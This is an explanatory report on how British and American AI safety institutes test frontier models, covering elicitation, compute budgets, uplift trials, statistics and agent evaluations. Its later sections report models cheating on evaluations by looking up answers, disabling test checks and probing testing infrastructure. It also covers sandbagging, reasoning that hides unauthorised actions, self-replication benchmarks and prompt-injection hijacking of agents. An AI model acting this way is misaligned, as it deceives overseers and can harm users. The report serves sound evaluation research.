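Testers try only some of the set-ups an attacker might use, so a model may be able to do more than its score shows. A score can also overstate a model's ability if the model cheats on the test or gets lucky.

A model's maximum capability can also rise after testing. In its early lessons of October 2024, the AI Security Institute noted that new tools, access to fine-tuning or better agent software could cause such an increase. A reassuring result therefore holds only for a limited time, even if the model's weights never change.

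UK AISI's July 2025 post *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research finding that elicitation can improve performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold. This is a difficulty for laws that use training compute to decide which models need close attention. With good elicitation, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, might perform as well as a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ operations and given a simple prompt. The gain depends on the task, so this range can't be used as a fixed correction.

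### Ways of drawing out more ability

Prompts are the easiest thing to change. A tester can ask the model to think about strategy before it acts, or to break a large task into smaller ones. Tools such as a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access let the model test its ideas as it goes. With an interpreter, for example, the model can run its code, read any error message and try again, so it doesn't have to get the code right the first time.

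An agent's scaffold guides how the agent revises its work and chooses its next step. Some set-ups use several copies of the model, which criticise or debate one another's answers. These set-ups cost more to run because every copy uses computing power.

Testers can also let a model try the same task many times. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a post by UK AISI staff, says that the institute mainly reports pass rates from its pre-deployment tests, usually counting a task as passed if the model succeeds at least once in several attempts. Extra attempts help an attacker who can recognise a success. Someone trying to break into a server knows at once when an attack has worked. But a novice with ten sets of laboratory instructions, only one of them correct, may not know which to follow and could spend weeks trying each. A high pass rate over many attempts is therefore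 more worrying in hacking than in biology.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so testers need the model's weights or a developer willing to run the training for them. The results can be hard to interpret, because a model that fails a task and then succeeds after training on thousands of worked examples may have learned the skill from those examples. This matters little to a risk assessment if an attacker could do the same training, but it matters a great deal to testers who want to know whether the model was hiding an ability it already had.

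### UK AISI's protocol

By 2025 UK AISI was running elicitation experiments in cyber, autonomous systems and criminal misuse, but the lessons from one model or task often didn't carry over to another. Its Science of Evaluations team spent two months standardising the work and introduced the resulting checklist in a July post.

An experiment under the protocol needs a baseline, which is the score from an ordinary set-up. If a new prompt scores 60 per cent, the researchers can't tell whether it is an improvement unless they know what the old prompt scored. They also choose a type of analysis and run a small pilot study, which can reveal a faulty set-up before they pay for the full experiment.

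They then try to improve the model's performance by fixing egregious failures, making sure it uses its tools properly, and trying prompting techniques that might help, such as asking it to reason step by step. UK AISI describes elicitation as "part science, part craft", and treats the more intuitive advice as evolving norms, which a working group coordinates. Researchers report their results in a consistent format and include the techniques that did not work, so that colleagues don't spend time on them again.

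The protocol also guards against tuning to the test, which makes a model look better than it is. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions, and the model's true success rate is 50 per cent with each prompt. Each score has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will be about 59 per cent on average, and the tester may conclude that she has found a better prompt. On new questions, the model would score about 50 per cent with that prompt.

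Under the checklist, researchers should avoid this by preventing data leakage, where information about the scored tasks influences the set-up. The checklist also covers differences between practice and scored tasks, since a prompt developed on easy tasks may be useless on hard ones. The Network's 2026 guidance includes NAAIMES members' version of this safeguard, the rule of thumb for dividing up a test's questions.

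METR (2024) had already published more detailed rules on what testers may repair and when. Testers first improve the agent on a separate development set of tasks, addressing the most important causes of failure in turn. If a failure is spurious, for example because a tool was broken, they can fix the problem and rerun the task, patch that one failure by hand, or count the run as a success. If the failure reflects a real limit of the model, they try in good faith to overcome it on the development set, but don't correct any such failures that remain in the final test.

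It is hard to decide which failures are spurious. An agent that gives up halfway through a task may lack the skill to continue, or may only need an instruction to keep trying. A tester who wants a high score could call almost any failure spurious, so outsiders need to see which failures the testers fixed.

Testers must also decide whose abilities to imitate. UK AISI points out that malicious users differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power. A lone novice may type simple questions into a chat window, while a well-funded group can write its own agent software and recognise a wrong answer. A test with heavy elicitation gives a reasonable estimate for the group but exaggerates what the novice could do today. UK AISI thinks such a test may still help to forecast what later models will do, perhaps with much less effort from the user.

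### How much computing power should a test allow?

An agent uses computing power with every token it reads or writes, so testers normally cap the number of tokens it can use in each attempt. In early 2026, UK AISI and the security company Irregular published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. They found that larger budgets raised success rates, and concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in cyber tasks. The Network's July 2025 exercise had found little benefit from very large budgets, but it used older models and different challenges.

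UK AISI followed this in the summer with *More compute, more capability*, which found that raising the caps used in standard agent evaluations changed the difficulty of the tasks agents could solve, their measured abilities, and the apparent speed of progress.

A cap on tokens can distort the measured trend if newer models make better use of a large budget. Suppose an older model solves 20 per cent of tasks with a million tokens and 22 per cent with ten million, while a newer one solves 30 per cent and 60 per cent. The newer model's lead is 10 percentage points with the smaller budget and 38 with the larger one. An institute that keeps the same cap for years to make its results comparable may therefore miss much of the progress. But if it raises the cap only for new models, some of the progress it reports will come from the larger budget.

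If ability keeps rising with the budget, there is no obvious figure for a government to report. One option is a fixed cap, which makes models easy to compare but may have little to do with what an attacker would spend. Matching the budget to a particular attacker is more relevant to the risk, but officials would need to know how much criminals and hostile states are willing to pay, and the answer would change as computing became cheaper.

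Cost per success is also useful to measure. If an attempt costs £200 and works one time in ten, an attacker can expect to pay £2,000 for each success. Hiring an expert for 20 hours at £60 an hour would cost £1,200, so the expert would be cheaper. If the price of computing fell by three quarters, the model's expected cost per success would fall to £500, and many more people could afford the attack even though the model's success rate had not changed.

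Officials would learn more from a curve of success against budget than from any single score, especially if the curve also marked what different attackers could plausibly afford. But every curve has to stop at the largest budget the institute could pay for, and a model that is still improving at that point might solve more tasks with a larger budget.

Testing at several budgets is expensive, and institutes also need repeated runs to reduce the effects of chance. UK AISI has released a free tool, optstop, to help limit the number of repeated runs. It continues testing where results are still uncertain and stops where an estimate is precise or stable enough. The computing power saved could go towards longer attempts.

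### When a model may be holding back

All of these measurements assume that the model is not sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Sandbagging can make every measurement too low, including a whole curve of results at different budgets. The resulting failures may look the same as those of a model that lacks the skill or was poorly prompted.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, would make selective underperformance easier. In April 2026, UK AISI reported on what an agent could learn about its surroundings from inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Staff put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on their research platform. Despite their initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, identified a human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

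An agent with that information could easily infer that it was in a test. The study is much weaker evidence about how the agent would then behave, since a model can recognise a test and still do its best. Awareness of being tested can also push scores on different tests in opposite directions. A model that acts to appear harmless might score too low on a test of hacking ability and too high on a test of whether it follows the rules.

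Researchers can study how to detect hidden abilities by testing models they know are hiding them. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared ways of recovering abilities from models altered to hide them. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden abilities of two kinds of altered model, but activation steering, which changes the numerical activity inside a model while it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered them.

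Combining techniques seemed to help, but Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever testers can use it. This strengthens the case for giving institutes deeper access to closed models, because a tester who can only send prompts might have missed the ability on the programming task. However, sandbagging might be harder to train out of a model that learned it by itself than out of one that researchers altered on purpose. Fine-tuning also usually requires examples of good performance, and for the most dangerous tasks, testers may have none they can safely use.

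In its December 2025 auditing game, UK AISI evaluated ten methods of detecting sandbagging models. In an auditing game, investigators examine models without knowing which have a hidden problem, while the organisers do know. The organisers can therefore count both the sandbagging models that a method misses and the honest models that it wrongly flags.

False accusations matter more outside the game, where sandbagging models may be rare. Suppose 20 out of every 1,000 models sandbag, and a method catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 10 per cent of honest models. It will flag 18 sandbagging models and 98 honest ones, so only about 16 per cent of the models it flags will be sandbagging. An institute could still use such a method to decide which models to examine more closely, but a flag would be poor grounds for accusing a developer of releasing a deceptive model.

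### How an uplift study works

Measuring a model's ability, however accurately, does not show how much the model helps people. An expert may already know what the model can tell her, and a novice may misunderstand a correct answer. Uplift studies measure how much the model helps, and researchers typically run them as randomised controlled trials, according to *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026) by Paskov, Wei and colleagues.

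In a simple study of how much a model helps people, researchers recruit participants with similar experience and randomly assign them to work with AI or, in the control group, with only the internet. Experts grade the results, ideally without knowing which group each participant was in. Randomisation makes it unlikely that one group does better just because its members are more talented, though this can still happen by chance in a small study.

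The choice of participants affects what the result means. Researchers who want to know whether AI helps amateur criminals will usually have to study students or other volunteers, who may be more or less determined than the criminals. Participants also differ in how well they use AI, so elicitation matters here too. An hour of training in writing prompts might increase the measured uplift without any change to the model.

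Choosing which outcome to measure involves a similar compromise. The most relevant outcome is whether somebody completes the whole task, but few novices may get that far. If none of 50 participants succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. Researchers can get more information from each person by counting completed steps instead, but someone who finishes eight steps out of ten may never manage the last two.

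Detecting a small effect takes a very large study. Suppose that 30 per cent of people succeed at a task with the internet alone and 35 per cent succeed with AI. With 50 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 9 percentage points, so a real effect of 5 points would be almost impossible to distinguish from chance. Researchers would need nearly 1,400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance. If AI raised the success rate from 30 to 50 per cent, about 90 per group would be enough. A small study that finds no significant uplift can therefore rule out a very large effect, but not a modest one that would matter if thousands of people used the model.

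Uplift studies take time because researchers have to design a safe task, recruit and train participants, and wait for them to finish. The comparison can also change during the study. Search engines now show answers written by AI, so a control group with ordinary internet access may be using AI as well. Researchers can block those answers to get a cleaner comparison, but fewer and fewer people use the internet without them. Paskov and colleagues regard the basic methods as well established, but think researchers have paid too little attention to how the methods interact with the unusual properties of frontier AI.

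### British studies of misuse and work

UK AISI had begun uplift studies by May 2024, and its agenda a year later included plans for more, covering cyber and criminal misuse. For the criminal misuse studies, it planned to include models designed to reason before answering and wanted subject experts to write the grading scheme.

As described, the criminal misuse study compares a model's output with a person's. This takes fewer resources than giving people AI and observing how they use it, and it shows whether the model can produce something better than a person would find by searching. It doesn't show whether a criminal could use the output. The planned cyber study would measure uplift more directly, since people in both groups would carry out the tasks.

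The published results are more limited than the plans. The Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 included evidence that models help non-experts succeed at laboratory work, which is the most relevant British finding on dangerous uplift. In February 2026, UK AISI and the government's new Future of Work Unit also published a pilot study of how much AI increases workers' productivity at common tasks. Dangerous uplift and productivity require much the same method, but productivity is far easier to study because researchers can use the real task and recruit people who do it.

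### The American draft and DualChem

The American centre has moved more slowly towards measuring uplift. According to ExecutiveGov, the centre's earlier draft on testing, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmarks and describes them as less effective for evaluations that involve people.

On 24 November 2026, NIST published the first public draft of SP 2400-801, on best practices for evaluating uplift. Comments are open until 22 February 2027, so a final version is some way off. Evaluators would benefit from a common standard. Medical researchers have one checklist for what to report from a randomised trial and another for what to include in its plan, and they often publish the plan. If AI evaluators did the same, readers could tell whether evaluators had changed a study's main outcome after the results came in.

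The centre is also interested in uplift at work. In March 2026, NIST announced a collaboration with OpenMined, whose software lets evaluators work with data that its owners don't want to hand over. One aim is to learn how to measure productivity gains. Companies hold much of the best evidence on this, but may be unwilling to share records of their employees' work, and AI developers also have confidential information.

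In chemistry, the centre has tried a quicker approach. DualChem, Scale AI's benchmark of October 2026, has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. Most earlier chemistry benchmarks used openly harmful requests, but these questions could have either a legitimate or a dangerous purpose. Scale's policy head, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry when the company asked which area of national security to start with. That is fairly good evidence that chemistry is a priority, since the centre was deciding where to direct a partner's work.

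Scale tested about 30 leading models, which were typically about 50 per cent accurate. The best reached roughly 67 per cent. With 600 questions, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the best model and the typical one. The models' judgements of how serious a question was often differed from the experts'. Even when a model identified that a question might have a harmful use, it usually answered. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

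Scale's research lead said the aim was to find out how much uplift a novice could get from a language model. DualChem can only approximate this, because it has no novices and no control group. If a model answered 67 per cent of the questions correctly but a novice with a search engine could find most of the same answers, the uplift would be small. The novice might also not know which questions to ask, not recognise which third of the answers are wrong, or lack the practical skill to use the right ones. The benchmark could also underestimate uplift, since a real user can ask follow-up questions and describe what went wrong in an experiment.

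DualChem can still help testers decide where to run a slower study. They can repeat it on every new model, and a sudden rise in accuracy would be a good reason to recruit human participants. Scale has kept the questions private. NIST similarly started a testing programme that uses sequestered data in July 2026, ExecutiveGov reported.

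## How do the institutes check that a score means what it seems to mean?

Better elicitation helps with scores that are too low, but a score can mislead in other ways. The test may cover a narrower skill than its name suggests, the result may depend on which questions happened to be included, or the model may have cheated. The institutes now have practical tools for handling chance and unreliable graders, but they still rely largely on judgement to decide whether a test measures the right thing.

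### What a benchmark measures

The "SWE" in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark, stands for software engineering. According to NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations*, the benchmark tests whether agents can fix bugs in real codebases. Engineers also decide what to build, design new systems and review each other's work, so a model that fixes 80 per cent of the bugs in the test hasn't shown that it can do 80 per cent of an engineer's job.

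A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro shows why this matters. The model did much better on a well-known public test of software engineering than on PortBench, CAISI's private one, so a buyer who saw only one score could easily misjudge the model. Training on the public test may explain part of the gap, but the tasks also differ.

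NAAIMES advises evaluators to define precisely what they want to measure before they choose a test. "Answering graduate-level science questions" is a better definition than "scientific reasoning" because it limits what anyone can claim from the result. Evaluators should also say what they have left out and measure each skill separately. For example, a maths test written in long paragraphs also measures reading, so a low score could reflect weak reading or weak maths.

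They then decide whether the benchmark measures the target directly, measures something related, or predicts a later outcome. An indirect test needs extra evidence, such as experts' knowledge of how real attacks happen. Automatic scoring also encourages evaluators to choose abilities that a machine can score easily over the ones they care about most.

None of these steps produces a number, so two careful evaluators can disagree about whether a test is valid. That could become a legal problem in Europe, because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires evaluations to show internal validity (the result has the cause the tester thinks it has), external validity (the result also holds outside the test) and reproducibility.

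### How AI 800-2 organises a test

CAISI's draft guide to automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, divides the work into three stages. Evaluators first write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result, then record whether each benchmark measures that target directly or is only a proxy (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). Suppose a city council wants a model to answer residents' questions about parking permits. A benchmark of general knowledge would be a weak proxy, because the answers must be correct under the council's own rules.

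The second stage is to design and run the test. The evaluation protocol covers everything that could affect the result, including the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the grading. According to the draft, protocols should allow fair comparisons, resemble real use, control costs and prevent cheating. These aims can conflict. For example, letting a model reason for longer may raise its score, but the council may not be able to afford that much computing for every question about parking.

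Evaluators also have to find faults in the test itself. NAAIMES, which built on the draft, recommends starting with small runs and recording the exact model version, settings and code. It also warns that the same model can perform differently on different companies' servers. A host may compress the model's weights to save money, or limit how much text the model can read. Evaluators should therefore compare their early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large difference.

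In the final stage, evaluators calculate the uncertainty, share the details and limit their claims to what they tested. The draft suggests they consider publishing results for individual questions as well as averages, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The council could then report that a model answered 90 per cent of its sample questions correctly, give a margin of error, and state that the test covered only questions in English.

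In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers welcomed this structure but thought the draft paid too little attention to reliability. They point out that accuracy counts an agent that returns an answer in the wrong format the same as one that deletes a company's database. The researchers tested 14 models, running each task five times, and found that accuracy had risen steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability had improved only slightly. They call these findings preliminary, and they used a limited set of benchmarks. Their advice would also be expensive to follow, since five runs cost about five times as much as one.

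### Accuracy on which questions?

The most common kind of score is ambiguous. When a model gets 60 per cent, that could describe how well it does on the test's questions or how well it would do on all similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), the centre's report on statistics, calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". The best estimate may be about 60 per cent for both, but the uncertainty can be very different.

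Here is an invented example. A model makes 10 attempts at each of 50 questions and gets 60 per cent of them right. A tester who treats the 500 attempts as independent calculates the standard error as

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

Now suppose that the model always passes 30 of the questions and always fails the other 20. The repeated attempts add no information, so the tester really has 50 results. The standard error for similar questions is

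√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 6.9 percentage points

The 95 per cent confidence interval is then roughly 46 to 74 per cent, compared with 56 to 64 in the first calculation. But if the tester cares only about these 50 questions, there is no uncertainty, since the model would score exactly 60 per cent every time. The standard error of 2.2 points is therefore too small for estimating performance on similar questions and too large for estimating it on these 50. It would be right for both only if the model had the same 60 per cent chance of answering each question correctly.

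NIST found that some pairs of models may differ significantly on a fixed benchmark but not across the wider group of similar questions. An official who wants to know which model is better at science in general should therefore be more cautious than one who cares only about the benchmark.

The wider estimate also assumes that the questions are a fair sample of the larger group, but benchmark writers rarely choose questions at random. If they kept only questions that earlier models got wrong, it is hard to say what larger group those questions represent, and the standard error doesn't account for that uncertainty.

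NIST recommends considering a generalised linear mixed model to get more out of the same data. This statistical method estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together, much like the method CAISI uses to estimate how far Chinese models lag. It accounts for the fact that ten attempts at one question provide less information than single attempts at ten different questions. "Generalised" means that it can handle results such as pass or fail, and "mixed" means that it treats some quantities, here the questions' difficulties, as a sample from a wider range.

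NIST tried this on results from 22 leading models and three benchmarks. When the method's assumptions fitted the data, it gave scores similar to a simple average but with narrower margins of error. It also showed that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard each question was for the models. The questions that are hard for models may differ from those that are hard for people, or the labels may be wrong. Either way, a tester can't assume that a model has reached expert level because it passes questions labelled "expert".

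The method can also separate variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question. A group of models averaged about 83 per cent on two reasoning tasks, one about tables of penguins and one about logical fallacies. Some penguin questions were much harder for the models than others, but their results on any one question were fairly consistent. The fallacy questions were more alike in difficulty, but the models were more likely to get the same question right once and wrong the next time. Testers can therefore get a more precise score by adding questions to the penguin task and attempts to the fallacy task. However, the method relies on more assumptions than a simple average, and testers can check only some of them. If the assumptions are wrong, the method's narrow margins of error will be misleading.

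### The British tools

UK AISI had released a similar method, HiBayES, nine months earlier, in May 2025. AISI describes it as a statistical framework that accounts for the hierarchical structure of advanced evaluations. Attempts are grouped within tasks, and tasks within larger groups. The method is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it as results come in.

Such methods are most useful when testers have little data, as they often do with expensive agent tests. Suppose an agent passes a hacking task in both of its attempts, but passes similar tasks only 40 per cent of the time. A simple average gives a success rate of 100 per cent on the first task. A hierarchical model gives a lower estimate, because two successes could easily be luck, and the estimate rises towards 100 per cent if the agent keeps passing. The model may underestimate the agent on a task that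 is unusually easy for it.

UK AISI's newer tool, optstop, uses the same kind of model to save computing power. An ordinary evaluation runs every task a fixed number of times, even if the result was clear after the first few. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* proposes treating testing as a sequence of measurements and deciding after each one whether more are worthwhile. The tool stops when the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing, and otherwise runs the full number of trials.

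Stopping early is riskiest when success is rare. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task 2 per cent of the time, it has a 36 per cent chance of failing all its first 50 attempts. A tester who stopped there might conclude that the model couldn't do the task. To reduce this risk, optstop requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1 per cent.

UK AISI tried the tool with three types of scoring and three levels of expected performance. Its paper *Optimal stopping* reports that the tool saved 57 to 97 per cent of the planned trials in every case without affecting the score estimates. The savings depend on how many trials the evaluators planned, so a team that already planned few trials would save less. The benchmarks included sets of maths and science questions, so the results are weaker evidence about long agent tasks, where savings would matter most. Evaluators can check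 this themselves by running a full test while the tool reports when it would have stopped.

The institute's third tool checks automatic graders, the language models that mark other models' answers. In the Network's exercise on agents, even the better grader's marks often differed from people's. Random mistakes make a score less precise, but systematic ones can make one model wrongly look better than another. If two models give equally good answers but one writes longer ones, a grader that favors long answers will score that model higher, and testing more questions will only make the tester more confident in the wrong result.

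In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) propose a framework for finding such biases while answering the study's main question. In this example, the statistical model could estimate the difference between the two AI models along with the effects of answer length and choice of grader, so the tester would not need a separate study of the grader. The framework can only account for biases that somebody thought to include, so people still have to read some of the answers and consider what else might be affecting the grades.

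Human grades can also correct an automatic grader's average. Suppose the grader passes 70 per cent of 1,000 answers. People then grade a random 100 of them, and pass 64 where the grader passed 72. The grader's pass rate was 8 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for the whole set is 62 per cent. NAAIMES recommends considering a more formal version of this method, called prediction-powered inference. The method is much cheaper than having people grade everything, but the size of the correction is very uncertain if the human sample is small.

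### When models cheat

An agent can also score highly without using the ability the test is meant to measure. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. Its cyber tasks ask a model to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system. Some models searched the internet for the answer, attacked systems that were not the target, or probed the testing software for the solution.

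All five models in the analysis tried to cheat, although nobody had prompted them to. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6, GPT-5.5 in 11.4, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8. These are minimum figures, because the language model that searched the records may have missed some cases. The smaller differences between models may be due to chance.

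In the most extreme case, UK AISI had set up a task incorrectly, so it was impossible to solve. The model tried to get into the institute's testing infrastructure by writing and running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but the institute thinks it could have worked against a less secure system.

CAISI had searched its own records for cheating in late 2025, using a different definition. It counts as cheating any solution that exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it, even if the model broke no stated rule. CAISI divides these cases into solution contamination, where the model finds the answer, and grader gaming, where it exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring.

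| Benchmark | How models cheated | Runs solved by cheating (minimum) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched online for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw | 4.8% |

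These percentages are not comparable with the British ones because CAISI counted runs in which a model solved the task by cheating, while UK AISI counted all attempts to cheat, including those that failed. CAISI's figures therefore show more directly how much cheating raised scores. If a model appeared to solve 20 per cent of the CVE-Bench tasks and 4.8 points of that came from cheating, its score without cheating would be about 15 per cent. On SWE-bench Verified, removing the cheating would barely change the score.

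Other tests have shown larger effects. Scale AI found that models' performance fell by about 15 per cent when it blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks. UK AISI says its staff read the transcripts behind its published capability results and, as far as they know, no undetected cheating has raised those scores. It also says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

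Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. UK AISI found no clear link and thinks a model's training matters more than its capability alone. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic found that more capable models generally cheated more, but they used impossible versions of common benchmarks, where cheating was the only way to pass. The difference in tasks may explain the different results.

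Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. In UK AISI's tests, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Reading their written reasoning was also unreliable. Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87 per cent of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the unauthorised action in 40 per cent of cases.

It is better to prevent cheating where possible. CAISI recommends setting clear rules, closing loopholes in the tasks and searching transcripts with AI tools. Testers can also cut off internet access, though this makes the test less realistic. They must also decide how to score a run in which the model cheated. Counting it as a success overstates the model's ability, but counting it as a failure may understate it, because the model might have solved the task legitimately had there been no shortcut.

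### Keeping the questions secret

Developers may also have trained a model on a test's questions, deliberately or by accident. The most direct defence is to withhold the questions from developers. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which began in July 2026, keeps its test data in an isolated environment that developers can't see into. Developers can volunteer their models for testing, and researchers can contribute original data and have NIST run leading models on it, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

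The first three tasks in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. They are very different from CAISI's weapons and cyber tests, and a different part of NIST manages the programme. In the quantum task, a model analyses part of a diagram of electrical measurements and estimates the probability that it shows zero, one or two quantum dots (tiny structures that can hold single electrons). NIST compares the answers with experts' labels and gives each score a 95 per cent confidence interval.

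Because the test is secret, outsiders can't check it. If the experts labelled some diagrams wrongly, a good model would lose marks and its developer would have no way to see why. The Princeton researchers found errors of this kind in the marking of τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. The errors made agents look overconfident when they had solved the task. When the researchers removed the tasks with known errors, almost all the agents' scores for predicting their own success improved. They could do this only because they could inspect the tasks and the answers.

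Test questions are also hard to keep secret with closed models, since a tester who uses the developer's own service has to send it the questions. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a "double-blind" method in which the model and the test run inside a protected computing environment that prevents the developer from reading the questions and the tester from copying the model's weights. An institute could then use the same secret test on several companies' models with less risk of leaking it, but the public would still have to take the institute's word that the questions were sound.

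## How do the institutes test AI agents?

The institutes usually test an agent by giving it a goal in a realistic environment and checking how far it gets. UK AISI has mostly studied what an agent could do for an attacker, while the American centre has also studied whether an attacker could make an agent act against its user. In July 2026, agents in a British test tried to attack real people, and both institutes have since published work on keeping the tests safe.

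### Why agents are harder to test than chatbots

Testing a chatbot means grading its answers, but an agent may take hundreds of steps to reach a result, and a mistake at any step can ruin it. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and can't recover from errors, it will finish a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9 per cent reliability per step, it will finish about 90 per cent of the time. This is only a rough estimate because real agents notice and fix some errors, but it helps explain why a small improvement in a model can produce a sudden jump in performance on long tasks.

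Long tasks also have more than one solution. The tester may design a task around one flaw in a network, but the agent might get in another way, which could be a better attack or a shortcut that shows nothing about its ability. The result also depends on whether the agent's tools work properly.

The last difficulty is that an agent with internet access can run code or send an email before any tester has read what it is doing, whereas a chatbot's harmful answer has no effect until somebody uses it. This is one reason institutes often test agents on simulated websites and networks.

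### From separate abilities to whole attacks

UK AISI began by testing the parts of a dangerous ability separately. According to its agenda, staff draw a diagram of the smaller abilities that the larger one depends on. If models can already do three of the four things a disaster requires, officials know to watch for the fourth.

The best-known product of this method is *RepliBench*, which AISI published in spring 2025 to detect whether agents are becoming able to copy themselves across the internet. To replicate, an agent would have to obtain money and computing power, copy a model's weights out of a secure system, set up the copy on another machine and keep it running. The benchmark has 20 groups of tasks. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50 per cent on 15 of them when allowed ten attempts at each task, but on only nine when given the hardest versions.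 Models could rent computers from cloud companies and write programs that spread themselves, but they had trouble passing the identity checks that banks and cloud companies use and setting up copies that would survive attempts to remove them.

An agent that can complete each stage of an attack separately won't necessarily complete the whole attack. With an independent 80 per cent chance of completing each of four stages, an agent would complete all four only about 41 per cent of the time. It might do worse if it lost track of its plan between stages, or better if it could go back and try another route. Testing the stages separately is therefore useful for early warning but doesn't give a good estimate of how likely a complete attack is.

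Cyber ranges are simulated networks that test whether an agent can carry out a whole attack. In March 2026, UK AISI published results for seven models on two ranges. The larger one, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, and UK AISI later used it to test Kimi K3. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. The best single attempt reached 22 steps. The other range simulated a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, and even the newest models completed fewer than two steps on average.

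The results for the company network were out of date within weeks. In April, Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps in that comparison, which allowed more computation. AISI then reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulations in full.

Counting steps gives testers far more information than recording only a pass or fail. Before April, every model would have scored zero on complete attacks, so a pass rate would have missed 18 months of progress. But the steps are not equally hard, and an agent that completes 16 easy ones may be much less than halfway to finishing. The company network was also undefended, as in the Kimi K3 test.

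### How quickly are the tasks getting longer?

UK AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete alone, measured by how long a human expert would need. At the end of 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months. By early 2026 its estimate was under five months. A length that doubles every eight months nearly triples in a year, while one that doubles every five months grows more than fivefold.

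AISI reported in May that the latest models had exceeded the faster trend. It also estimated that METR's measure, the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time, was doubling every 4.2 months. METR's tasks mostly involve software rather than hacking, so the similar pace is some evidence that the trend is not limited to AISI's tests.

The institute describes its set of tasks as narrow, and most are self-contained problems. An agent that can do ten hours of work on one of these might still fail at as much work inside a defended company, where it would have to stay hidden and deal with people. The figures also depend on estimates of how long experts take and on how much computing the testers allow. A trend through a few leading models can change direction with the next release, so it is much better evidence about the past two years than about the next two.

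### Can an attacker turn an agent against its user?

In a hijacking study that NIST published in January 2025, US AISI tested how often an agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in the data it reads.

The study used AgentDojo, a free set of simulated environments created by academic researchers. The environments include an office with email, a calendar and stored files, as well as a bank, a travel service and a workplace chat program. In each test, the user gives the agent an ordinary job, and the data it needs for that job contains an instruction from an attacker. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

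The testers first used the strongest attack already in AgentDojo, which hijacked an agent based on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11 per cent of attempts. Red teamers at UK AISI then wrote new attacks aimed at this model, using some of the office tasks for practice. On tasks they had kept back for the final test, their best attack worked 81 per cent of the time. A company that relied on the first figure would have greatly overestimated the agent's security. A model that resists every published attack, as GLM-5.2 later did in CAISI's tests, may still be vulnerable to a new one.

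The American team also added more harmful goals for the attacker, including running malicious programs, stealing large amounts of data and sending personalised phishing emails. Results differ widely between such tasks, which the average doesn't show. An agent that can be tricked into sending a harmless message but never into stealing files is much safer than one with the opposite weakness, even if their average scores are the same.

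Repeating the attacks also raised their average success rate across five of the attacker's tasks, from 57 per cent with one attempt to 80 per cent with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of working, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed. The observed 80 per cent suggests that the agent consistently resisted in about a fifth of cases, while in others its response varied between attempts. Since an attacker can easily send the same message many times, the result for 25 attempts is probably more useful.

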